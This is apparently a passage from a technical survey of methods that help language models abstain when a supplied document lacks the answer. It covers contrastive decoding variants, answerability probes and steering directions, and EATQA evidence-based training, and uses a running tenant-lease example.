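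The last row of the table applies the same formula to the lease. The probability of abstention recovers from 0.14 to 0.37, but "60 days" is still the most probable answer. The formula preserves the effect of the instruction, but the comparison between the runs without the instruction still boosts the distracting figure.

A second test used VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, in which some photographs do not show what the person asked about. Qwen3-VL abstained on 15% of the unanswerable questions with the older method and no instruction. With the instruction and the new formula, it abstained on 70%, though a third of its abstentions were on answerable questions. Much of the increase probably came from the instruction, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe as the main source of abstentions. Their experiments also depended on the instruction's wording, which they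 chose separately for each model.

### Contrastive decoding with abstention

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, made abstention a separate part of the calculation. Their method, contrastive decoding with abstention, blends the predictions from three prompts:

- a memory prompt, which contains only the question;
- a document prompt, which contains the document and the question;
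- an abstention prompt, which also tells the model to abstain if it cannot answer.

The system adds the three sets of logits after multiplying each by a weight:

final logits = w_m · logits_memory + w_d · logits_document + w_a · logits_abstention

The weights add up to 1 and can change at every token. The system sets them based on how confident the model is under the first two prompts. It measures confidence by entropy, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

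Some prompts produce lower entropy than others whatever the question, so raw values are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues therefore run each prompt again with the placeholders "[QUESTION]" and "[CONTEXT]" instead of real text. The confidence *r* is the fraction by which the real text lowers the entropy, or 0 if it doesn't lower it. If the entropy is 4 with placeholders and 1 with the real question, *r* is 0.75. The weights are

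w_m = r_m² / (r_m + r_d)  w_d = r_d² / (r_m + r_d)  w_a = 1 − w_m − w_d

Suppose the tenant's question gives r_m = 0.2 and r_d = 0.3, so the model is unsure both with and without the lease. Then w_m = 0.08, w_d = 0.18 and w_a = 0.74, and the abstention prompt dominates. But if the model confidently misreads the deposit clause, r_d might be 0.9. The document prompt then gets a weight of 0.74 and the abstention prompt gets only 0.23. Entropy measures how sure the model is, and a model can be sure of "60 days" without any support from the lease.

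A second version, with momentum, limits sudden changes in the weights by combining 70% of the previous token's weights with 30% of the new ones. In one example, the model correctly began an answer from memory with "International Bank". The basic version then completed it as "International Bank for Reconstruction and Development", a name mentioned in an irrelevant passage, while the version with momentum gave the correct answer.

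#### A test with four combinations of knowledge

To test the method, Kim and colleagues needed to know which questions each model could answer from memory. They asked each model every question ten times without a document. They counted a question as answerable from memory if at least eight of the model's answers were correct and as not answerable from memory if none were, and dropped the rest.

They then paired each question with two passages. The relevant passage contained the answer, and the model had to answer correctly with it in at least eight of ten attempts. The irrelevant passage was the most similar one from another example, provided that the model got the question wrong with it all ten times. Half of the questions were known and half unknown, which gave four equally common combinations. Only an unknown question with an irrelevant passage counted as unanswerable.

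Kim and colleagues report F1 scores for answering and for abstaining. The percentages below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions. They are calculated from those scores, the share of correct answers, and the share of unanswerable inputs, which is a quarter.

| Method | Abstained when unanswerable | Abstained when answerable | Correct when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document prompt | 1% | under 1% | 67% |
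| Context-aware decoding | 1% | under 1% | 64% |
| Abstention prompt | 76% | 38% | 51% |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention, with momentum | 61% | 19% | 71% |

Context-aware decoding almost never abstained, which is unsurprising because neither of its prompts gave it that option. The 67% for the document prompt follows from the test's design, in which two of the three answerable combinations include a passage the model had already used successfully and the third includes one that had misled it every time.

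Compared with the abstention prompt, which adds almost no overhead, contrastive decoding with abstention abstained less often on unanswerable questions, but it halved the rate of over-abstention and gave many more correct answers. Its advantage came from answering more of the questions that counted as answerable, since it was no better at identifying unanswerable ones.

Some of those extra answers would be wrong under the document-only standard. Kim and colleagues want the model to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant, and they report that other methods over-abstained most in that situation. For the tenant, abstaining there would be correct, so the plain abstention prompt might do better under that standard.

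The comparison with placeholders accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, F1 fell from 72.1 to 59.4 for answering and from 55.5 to 52.1 for abstaining, close to the scores of the abstention prompt alone. The full method also did better than fine-tuning the same model to answer or say "unknown", even when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. But it took about two and a half times as long as ordinary decoding.

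The method did not transfer well to every newer model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues adapted it to images and found that the placeholder calculation sometimes gave abstention a negative weight. On the food photographs, Qwen3-VL's combined score for correct answers and justified abstentions was 2.8%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary decoding. The method was designed for text, but this result shows that its weights can fail badly.

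### Deciding when to use the document

Much of the work in 2026 tries to keep the benefits of context-aware decoding without damaging answers that were already right. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, use the term "neutral regression" for cases where an unhelpful passage makes a model abandon a correct answer. Their method usually picks one of the two runs instead of mixing them. At each token it applies these rules in order:

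1. If the runs with and without the document give similar probabilities, and the run without it clearly prefers one token, use the run without it.
2. Otherwise, if the run with the document prefers one token by at least 5 percentage points, use that run.
3. Otherwise, fall back on a form of context-aware decoding.

The first rule requires a lead of at least 30 percentage points and a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities) of no more than 0.3.

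With the invented probabilities from the first lease table, the divergence is only about 0.03, but without the lease "30 days" is more likely than "Not stated" by only 10 points, so the first rule doesn't apply. The second rule applies, and the most likely token with the lease is "30 days". No-Worse decoding therefore avoids the misreading but still gives the tenant a guess from memory.

Tao and Agrawal did use passages that lacked the answer. In one example, the question was when the United States normalized relations with China, and the passage mentioned an announcement in 1978. Ordinary decoding with the passage answered "1978", as did three contrastive methods. No-Worse decoding gave the correct date from memory, January 1, 1979.

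These passages closely resemble the lease, but the scoring standard is the opposite. The researchers counted only the remembered answer as correct, prompted the model for "just the fact or name", and didn't score abstention. The experiment tests whether a model can ignore a distracting passage, not whether it can report that the passage lacks the answer.

The improvement from No-Worse decoding can be small, even by its own standard. In one check of 100 questions with distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% correctly without the passage and 29% with it. No-Worse decoding raised the 29% only to 31%. Its advantage was clearer on questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently without a passage. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested it on their six models and found that it stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary sampling on both contradictory and ordinary passages.

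GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 also lost accuracy when given distracting passages, so the problem was not limited to small open models. Tao and Agrawal could not test their remedy on either model because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary logits.

#### Checking whether the answer appears in the passage

Lee, Lee and colleagues propose Accept-or-Repair, which starts with an ordinary answer and keeps it if those words occur in the passage. If they don't, it tries up to two contrastive methods and returns the first replacement that does occur there. It raised the average score by 12.5 points on passages that contradicted the model's memory and by 2.3 on ordinary ones, more than any of the eight alternatives tested.

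This procedure could make matters worse on the incomplete lease. The guess "30 days" and the correct answer "Not stated" both fail the check because the lease contains neither phrase. In either case the method searches for a replacement, and "60 days" passes. If it finds no supported replacement, it still returns an answer. This behaviour is sensible when the passage supports an answer, as every passage in the main experiments did.

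### Separating the instruction from the document

Context-aware decoding changes two things between its runs when the prompt says "Answer the question using the passage". The second run has no passage, and its instruction can no longer mention one. Lee, Park and Lim separate these changes in a method called factorized contrastive decoding, published in November 2026. It compares the full prompt with two altered versions:

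- In the first, the instruction says to use the model's own knowledge and ignore the passage.
- In the second, the passage comes from a different question.

If ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E are its log-probabilities under the altered instruction and the altered passage, the token's score is

ℓ + γ_D (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E (ℓ − ℓ_E)

The two strengths, γ_D and γ_E, play the role of α. Lee, Park and Lim set the instruction's strength to 1 and the passage's to 0.5, after finding that replacing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answers about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. The instruction mattered most when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so they could emphasize the instruction with little harm to ordinary answers.

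On the six models used in *Accept or Repair*, the average score rose by 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding got wrong 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for the factorized method. The factorized method needs three runs over full-length prompts and takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling.

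Lee, Park and Lim also tested it on passages from the FaithEval benchmark that lack the answer. They prompted the models to reply "unknown" in that case. The share of correct abstentions rose from 44.1% with ordinary sampling to 50.0%, and all six models improved. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, from 43.1% to 54.8%, while Mistral-7B rose only from 40.1% to 43.0%.

The altered instruction probably explains the gain. It removes the request to reply "unknown" and tells the model to use its own knowledge, so the model should rarely abstain in that run, and subtracting the run makes "unknown" more likely. The run with an unrelated passage keeps the request, so the model should abstain often there. Subtracting that run makes "unknown" less likely, but at only half the strength.

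The evidence is still limited. Even with the factorized method, the models answered half of the unanswerable questions, and Lee, Park and Lim compared it only with ordinary sampling on these passages. They also did not test answerable passages with the same "unknown" instruction, so part of the increase could come from models abstaining more often in general. EATQA, a training method that was also compared with context-aware decoding, teaches the model which evidence supports an answer, while the factorized method has no such check.

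## Signs inside the model that the answer is missing

Researchers have examined the calculations behind a model's output probabilities to find out whether they contain some sign that the document lacks the answer, even when the model invents one. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for such a sign in Flan-T5-XXL, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, three instruction-following models with 11 to 30 billion parameters.

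They used SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They made Natural Questions items unanswerable by replacing the supporting paragraph with the most similar other paragraph from the same article. In MuSiQue's unanswerable items, similar but unhelpful paragraphs replace some of the paragraphs the question needs.

The experiments mostly measured whether a model abstained on the right questions. The F1 score for this is different from the one for shared words. *P* is the fraction of abstentions that were justified, and *R* is the fraction of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

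### Telling the model that it may abstain

The plain prompt only asked for an answer. A second prompt added a hint such as "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'". The table shows the F1 scores for Flan-UL2 and for a linear probe, a simple classifier described below. The last row shows the F1 score from abstaining on every question, calculated from the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

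| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Prompt with hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Linear probe, plain prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Abstaining on every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The hint greatly increased F1 for all three models, but it lowered exact match on answerable questions by 7.1% on average, so some of the new abstentions were unjustified. The wording also mattered. On a small development set from SQuAD, Flan-T5's overall exact match was 85.0 with the hint above, but only 60.5 with an instruction to reply "IDK" if it didn't know the answer.

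### Abstentions among the lower-ranked answers

Slobodkin and colleagues then returned to the plain prompt and examined the model's other candidate answers. Beam search keeps the *k* most probable partial answers at each step and normally outputs the most probable complete answer. They changed the last step so that the system abstained if any of the *k* final candidates was an abstention.

If the candidates for the tenant's question are "60 days", "30 days" and "unknown", in that order, ordinary beam search returns "60 days", while the modified version abstains. With three candidates, this change raised Flan-UL2's F1 for abstention on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 65.4.

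A long enough list of candidates might include "unknown" for almost any question, so the test must also include answerable questions. On those, the change lowered exact match by at most about 8 points for any model, dataset or number of candidates. Abstentions therefore appeared in the list more often when the answer was missing.

### The linear probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Slobodkin and colleagues took the last layer's hidden state *h* for the first token of the answer and trained a classifier on it:

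probability that the question is unanswerable = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the vector *w* and the number *b* but leaves the language model unchanged. Each probe was trained on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

With the plain prompt, the probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4 across the three models and datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, the probe on Flan-UL2's hidden states judged answerability much better than the model's answers did. Adding the hint barely changed the probes' scores, except for OPT-IML on MuSiQue. The hint seems to have changed how the models used information about answerability more than whether they had it.

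The probes' scores on Natural Questions, 85.5 to 87.3, are less impressive than they look because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable, so abstaining every time would score 81.6. Slobodkin and colleagues instead compared the probes with classifiers trained on the model's input embeddings, which scored below 50. This was a weak baseline because those embeddings carry no information about the passage as a whole.

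### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts answerability, but not that the model uses this information to decide whether to answer. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the last hidden state, so the probe may partly be measuring how close "unanswerable" came to being the top choice. In that case, the probe and the beam search would be detecting much the same thing.

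The probes might also be detecting something simpler than answerability. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports that the share of a question's words found in the passage separates answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573, close to chance, when the unanswerable questions were written about the passage. A probe could therefore do well on mismatched passages by detecting word overlap. The unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote for SQuAD 2.0 largely remove that clue, so the probes' scores on them are the 2023 study's best evidence that probes detect answerability.

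A third possibility is that the probe itself has learned to do the task, a general concern about probing that *Grounding Probes* (2026) also notes. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by shuffling the training labels. The researchers trained probes on 16 models to tell whether five documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory, after replacing names so that the models could not answer from memory. The probes were 69–91% accurate with the real labels and 33% accurate, the rate expected by chance, with shuffled ones.

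A classifier that used only the words in the question and documents reached 36%. This doesn't rule out word overlap, because such a classifier weighs each word separately and cannot check whether a word appears in both the question and the documents.

Huq and colleagues also compared the probes with four prompts that told the models when not to answer. The table shows the share of cases each approach classified correctly in three of the better models, averaged over the prompts.

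| Model | Sufficient: prompts | Sufficient: probe | Insufficient: prompts | Insufficient: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 69% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 73% | 85% | 66% | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 41% | 86% | 97% | 93% |

For two of these models, prompting was at least as good as the probe at detecting missing answers. OLMo's probe was better than prompting mainly because it correctly identified far more of the contexts that contained the answer.

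### Using a probe on other datasets

If a probe detects missing answers in general, it should work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Slobodkin and colleagues found that their probes lost accuracy on the other two datasets but stayed well above the embedding baseline.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found larger and less predictable losses in Gemma 2. Their probes were right on about 90% of SQuAD questions, but accuracy elsewhere varied widely. They also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The best single features reached about 80% on SQuAD, and their accuracy elsewhere also varied. One layer had features that worked well on yes/no questions, but choosing features by their performance on SQuAD missed them.

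A less flexible method has transferred better. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

The score for a new question is the component of its hidden state along *v*, and the question counts as unanswerable if the score exceeds a threshold. Lavi and colleagues calculated such a direction for every layer and several token positions in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They kept the direction that most increased the probability of "unanswerable" when added to the hidden state. The chosen layers were near the middle of the models.

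On the dataset used to find the direction, it detected slightly fewer unanswerable questions than a trained probe did. On other datasets, the share it detected fell by 7% on average, compared with 30% for the probe. MuSiQue was an exception, where the probe's overall F1 was 8 to 12 points higher than the direction's. Lavi and colleagues also read 100 of the direction's errors and attributed 26 to incorrect labels in the datasets.

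In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. They compared the direction with asking the model whether the passage was sufficient, and with two ways of training it to make that judgment.

| Method | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | – |
| Direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
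| Small trained network that edits hidden states | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Training gave the best results on familiar data, but on new data both trained versions did worse than simply asking the model. They had probably learned features of one dataset as well as answerability. A direction calculated from two averages is less able to learn such features, though it can still pick up surface clues. In a separate test that created insufficient contexts by swapping in unrelated text, Luo and colleagues found that a direction could separate sufficient from insufficient contexts at an early layer. They doubt that a judgment of sufficiency could have formed by then.

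The direction also needs a new threshold for each dataset. Luo and colleagues used the median score, which worked because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. If the lease lacked answers to only a tenth of tenants' questions, a median threshold would make the system abstain on half of all questions, and at least four out of five abstentions would be wrong.

### Irrelevant and misleading documents

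An irrelevant document is easier to recognize than one on the right subject that lacks the answer. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) compares how the two affect hidden states in Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. Yeh and Li gave each model a question with a relevant document, a distracting one (similar to the question but no help in answering it), a random one, or none.

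Random documents moved the final hidden state far from where it was without a document, while relevant documents moved it much less. Larger shifts accompanied more abstention. This is only a correlation, and some of it is unavoidable, because a model about to write "The document does not say" must have a different final hidden state from one about to write a name.

When Gemma could not answer a trivia question from memory, it abstained 98% of the time if given a random document. If given a distracting document, it abstained 74% of the time and answered wrongly 25% of the time. The tenant's lease is this kind of distracting document.

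Most of this caution came from instruction tuning. On questions Gemma could answer from memory, the base version abstained 4% of the time when given a random document, while the instruction-tuned version abstained 98% of the time. This is an improvement under the document-only standard, but Yeh and Li consider it a drawback because the model abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

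Random documents also separated earlier in Llama 4 Scout, by layer 23, whereas relevant and distracting ones overlapped until about layer 35 and never fully separated. Yeh and Li conclude that models have limited ability to tell relevant documents from distracting ones. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of hidden states with thousands of dimensions. In the same study, hidden states with a relevant document and with no document lay close together in the plots, yet a linear probe distinguished them with high accuracy.

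### Changing the signal

Researchers can test whether a model uses the answerability information in its hidden states by altering that information and seeing whether the answers change. Slobodkin and colleagues erased it with a projection that changes the hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering answerability. Applying the projection to Flan-UL2 as the model wrote its first token lowered the F1 for abstention on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the projection removed some other useful information too. The larger effect on abstention still suggests that the model was using the answerability information.

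Lavi and colleagues instead added their direction to the hidden state or subtracted it, a technique called steering:

new h = h + α · v / |v|

The share of questions on which the models abstained, averaged over both models and all four datasets, changed as follows.

| Steering | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 (towards abstention) | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| α = −2 (away from abstention) | 19.4% | 2.0% |

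The direction clearly affects abstention, which is partly expected because Lavi and colleagues selected it for that effect. But strong steering made the models abstain on nearly everything. Adding the same vector to every hidden state makes the model more likely to abstain on every question, much like raising the no-answer threshold τ in an extractive reader.

The direction may also affect whether the model declines for reasons other than a missing answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, invented subjects and harmful requests. Steering with any one also changed how often the model declined in the other situations. They did not test supplied documents, but a direction for missing answers could reflect the same general tendency to decline. Confidence also affects abstention.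 In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%.

Huq and colleagues made a more specific change by replacing one question's hidden state with another's. When they inserted a state from a question with insufficient documents into one with sufficient documents, probes at later layers switched to "insufficient" more than 70% of the time in instruction-tuned models. Most of the answers changed too, but the researchers measured changes in wording and meaning and didn't count abstentions. They conclude that the signal influences the text but doesn't fully explain it.

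A system can avoid indiscriminate steering by abstaining only when the score crosses a threshold. Luo and colleagues built such a system and combined it with a small network trained to improve the model's answers. They counted a response as correct if it correctly answered an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one. On RepLiQA, whose documents are invented so the model cannot have memorized them, accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, partly because its answers improved. On SQuAD 2.0, accuracy rose only from 82.6% to 83.5%, and on the full version of MuSiQue it fell from 50.8% to 50.4%.

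## EATQA: learning question, evidence and answer from one another

EATQA, short for evidence-enhanced triplet generation, trains a model to connect an answer to the sentences in a document that support it. Probes can show that a model's hidden state contains information about whether a document answers a question, but they don't identify those sentences. Du, Zhang and Zhao (2024) proposed EATQA in *Evidence-Enhanced Triplet Generation Framework for Hallucination Alleviation in Generative Question Answering* for cases where a generated answer does not follow from the document. Du and Zhao (2025) published the conference version under the same title.

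The method works with triplets of a question, an answer and the evidence for that answer. If the tenant's lease still had its missing page, one triplet might be:

- **Question:** "What is the notice period?"
- **Evidence:** "Either party may end this lease on 30 days' notice."
- **Answer:** "30 days"

The model learns to produce the question, the evidence and the answer, each from the other two. Rebuilding the question could expose a misreading. Suppose the model reads the incomplete lease and picks the deposit clause as its evidence and "60 days" as its answer. It would then probably reconstruct the question as "How soon must the landlord return the deposit?", which is not what the tenant asked.

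### Choosing the answer that explains the question

Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, had already used question reconstruction to choose answers. Most systems learn the probability of an answer given the question. Lewis and Fan argued that this lets a model stop learning too early, because it learns little more from an example once any clue makes the right answer likely. One of their passages names only one film producer, so a model can answer a long question about which Bond producer denied a rumour by finding that name and ignoring the rest of the question.

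Their model instead learns the probability of the question and answer together, given the document *c*:

p(q, a | c) = p(a | c) × p(q₁ | a, c) × p(q₂ | a, c, q₁) × …

The first factor is how likely *a* is to be the answer to some question about the document. The others measure how well the answer and document predict each word of the question. To answer a question, the system takes the 250 spans that score highest on the first factor, calculates how probable the actual question is given each one, and returns the span with the highest product of the two.

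In one example, the passage gives the acceleration due to gravity near the Earth's surface, and a distracting sentence adds that objects fall about five times faster on Mars. The word "Earth" in the question is far more probable if the answer is the figure for Earth, so the model chooses that figure over the distractor.

Lewis and Fan tested this on deliberately biased data. Each training set had about 1,000 SQuAD questions whose answer was the only number, date or person in the passage, so a model could learn just to look for the right type of answer. The test passages contained several candidates of that type. Their model's exact-match score was 58.5% for numbers, 64.7% for dates and 53.1% for people. Two conventional models scored 40% or less on all three.

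Another experiment is closer to the problem of missing answers, because the system received a whole Wikipedia article, and most of the paragraphs would not have contained the answer. It chose a candidate answer from each paragraph and returned the one with the highest score. It reached an F1 of 78.4, compared with 75.9 for the best earlier system, although it had trained only on single paragraphs that contained the answer.

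But one paragraph in the article always had the answer, so the system only had to rank the candidates. Given just the incomplete lease, it would return the span that best explained the question, even if none explained it well, and that could easily be "60 days". A minimum score would let it abstain, though a good cut-off might be hard to find because a question with rare words is improbable under every answer.

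### Round-trip consistency

A related check begins with an answer instead of a question. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used it to make training data from unlabelled text:

1. One model picks a possible answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a passage about Boston's first World Series.
2. A second model writes a question for it: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
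3. A third model answers that question from the passage.
4. The system keeps the example only if the two answers match.

The filter helped, but agreement between models is weak evidence that an example is correct. When the researchers checked examples by hand, 39% of the 46 that had passed the filter were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. Even so, the examples that passed improved training. With a stronger question generator and six models combined, the system reached an F1 of 89.1 on SQuAD 2.0, just below the human score of 89.5.

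Alberti and colleagues also added unanswerable examples by pairing a generated question with a different part of the same Wikipedia page. These resemble the mismatched paragraphs that Rajpurkar and colleagues had found too easy, but they still taught the model that some passages lack the answer.

Later work used the same filter with newer models. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) had GPT-2 write the questions, and *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) had GPT-4 both write the examples and check them. A model that checks its own examples can repeat the mistake it made when writing them, and so accept a wrong answer.

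Alberti and colleagues suggested combining their approach with Lewis and Fan's. EATQA does something similar. It trains a model to reconstruct questions and filters its training data by checking whether the model can recover a known answer.

### Making evidence without labels

EATQA needs evidence for every training question, and Du and Zhao have the model produce it:

1. The model reads the document and question and writes several candidate pieces of evidence, each with a different random seed.
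2. The system discards any candidate whose text is not in the document.
3. The model answers the question from each remaining candidate, without seeing the rest of the document.
4. The system keeps the candidates that lead to the gold answer, which is the reference answer supplied with the dataset.

The second step removes invented evidence, and the last two remove real but unhelpful sentences. With the complete lease, the rent clause would pass the second step, but the model should not be able to get "30 days" from it.

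The model might still answer "30 days" from memory, and the filter would then keep the rent clause as evidence. This could happen often, because in one of Du and Zhao's tests Llama 2 answered 34.8% of the questions correctly without any document. Du and Zhao do not report how often the filter kept irrelevant sentences.

They could have measured this, because both of their main datasets came with human evidence labels. For MultiRC, introduced in *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018), the question writers also listed the sentences needed to answer each question. For QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers introduced in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021), annotators selected the evidence.

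The filter also needs a gold answer, so a system can't use it to check evidence for a tenant's new question. When a training question's gold answer is "unanswerable", almost any irrelevant sentence could lead the model to that answer and pass as evidence. Du and Zhao do not explain how they handled such questions, although about a tenth of QASPER's questions are unanswerable.

### The three training tasks

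Once the evidence is ready, the same model trains on three tasks. Write *e* for the evidence.

- **Evidence generation:** The model receives the document, question and answer, and writes the evidence. The loss is L_E = −log p(e | c, q, a).
- **Question answering:** The model receives the document, question and evidence, and writes the answer. The loss is L_A = −log p(a | c, q, e).
- **Question reconstruction:** The model receives the evidence and answer, and writes the question. The loss is L_Q = −log p(q | c, e, a).

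Each loss is the ordinary next-token loss, summed over the tokens of the target text. If the correct answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is −ln(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 1.02. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss.

Du and Zhao contradict themselves about the third task. Their formula and description of the prompt include the document, but they say in discussing the results that the model does not receive it. This matters because a model given the whole lease may predict the question from other clauses or headings, whereas a model without the lease has to rely on the evidence and answer.

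The full loss adds a fourth term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L = 0.3 L_E + (L_A + 0.5 KL) + 0.3 L_Q

Du and Zhao chose the weights by trying values between 0.1 and 1 on development data. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Answering without writing evidence first

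During training, the model receives the evidence when it answers. A user supplies only a question and a document, so the model would normally have to write the evidence first and then answer from it. The KL term is meant to make this extra step unnecessary.

Let P(a) be the probability that the model gives an answer when it sees the question and full document, and let Q(a) be the probability when it sees the question and evidence. The term is

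KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so minimizing it trains the model to answer from the full document as it would from the evidence alone.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "30 days" and 0.4 to "60 days" when given the complete lease, and 0.9 and 0.1 when given only the notice clause. The divergence is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Moving the complete-lease probabilities towards 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the divergence.

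Du and Zhao make an error in deriving this term. They start from a lower bound on the joint log-probability of the evidence, question and document, and average over answers drawn from Q. That average gives KL(Q‖P), but they write KL(P‖Q). The correct version, which is about 0.23 in the lease example, mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to answers that the evidence supports, whereas the printed version mainly penalizes it for favouring answers that the evidence makes unlikely. Both are zero when P and Q are equal, so the mistake may not matter much in practice.

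A low divergence doesn't show that an answer is right. If the model confidently answers "60 days" from both the incomplete lease and the deposit clause, the two sets of probabilities match and the divergence is close to zero. The model also writes no evidence when it answers a user, so the tenant gets no quotation to check.

### Does Bayes' rule justify the training?

Du and Zhao motivate the tasks with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the question, evidence and document, is

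P(a | q, e, c) = P(a, c) × P(e | a, c) × P(q | e, a, c) / P(q, e, c)

They conclude that improving evidence generation and question reconstruction directly improves answering, because both probabilities appear in the numerator. But the denominator, the sum of the numerators for every possible answer, also depends on the model. If it grows by the same proportion as the correct answer's numerator, or by more, the correct answer does not become more probable.

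Suppose the only possible answers are "30 days", which is correct, and "60 days", with numerators of 0.02 and 0.01. The correct answer's probability is 0.02 / 0.03, or 67%. If training raises both numerators to 0.04, the model gets better at producing the evidence and question from the correct answer, but that answer's probability falls to 50%.

Lewis and Fan leave out the denominator when choosing an answer, which is valid because the model is fixed and the denominator is the same for every answer. This shortcut doesn't work during training, because training changes the model. They saw a version of this problem in practice, where their model could become good at predicting questions in general while ignoring the answer it was given. They therefore added a final stage of training that included the denominator, approximated with the 100 most likely answers, which raised exact match from 72.3%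 to 76.8%.

EATQA's losses also don't fit the equation exactly. The equation's evidence term leaves out the question, but the model receives the question when it learns to write evidence. Du and Zhao also train the model directly on answers through L_A, which makes a failure like the one in the example less likely. The other two tasks may still help by making the model pay attention to useful sentences, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee this, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

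### The Osprey example

Du and Zhao illustrate question reconstruction with a MultiRC passage about the Osprey military aircraft. The question is how long the Air Force took to begin using the Osprey after flights resumed. According to the passage, flights resumed in 2002, the Air Force "began using Ospreys in 2008 after testing the aircraft in 2006", and the Marines first deployed the aircraft in 2007.

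Du and Zhao compare two readings:

| Evidence | Answer | Reconstructed question |
|---|---|---|
| Flights resumed in 2002, and testing took place in 2006 | 4 years | How long did the Air Force take to begin using the aircraft? |
| Flights resumed in 2002, and the Marines deployed it in 2007 | 5 years | How long did the Marines take to deploy the aircraft? |

The second reconstruction mentions the Marines instead of the Air Force, which exposes the mistake. Du and Zhao treat the first reading as correct because its reconstruction matches the original question.

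The answer in the first row also seems to be wrong. The Air Force tested the aircraft in 2006 but began using them in 2008, six years after flights resumed. If "4 years" is the gold answer in the dataset, EATQA's filter would reject evidence that led the model to the better answer of six years.

In this example, reconstructing the question caught an answer about the wrong organization but missed one based on the wrong event. The tenant's case looks more like the first mistake, since the deposit clause and the notice period concern different things, so the check might catch "60 days". However, EATQA reconstructs questions only during training and never compares a reconstruction with what the user asked.

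### Results on MultiRC and QASPER

MultiRC has about 6,000 questions on 871 short texts, including news articles, stories and school science books. Each question needs information from at least two sentences, and other annotators confirmed that no single sentence was enough. QASPER has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. The people who wrote the questions had read only a paper's title and abstract.

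Du and Zhao compared EATQA with plain Llama 2 and with three other methods on the same models: RAG with a separate search model, context-aware decoding, and RHO, which was designed for dialogue and uses a knowledge graph.

| Method | MultiRC exact match, 7B | QASPER F1, 7B | MultiRC exact match, 13B | QASPER F1, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.2 | 42.4 | 62.0 | 45.1 |
| RAG | 58.1 | 43.9 | 63.1 | 44.9 |
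| Context-aware decoding | 58.2 | 43.1 | 63.5 | 45.8 |
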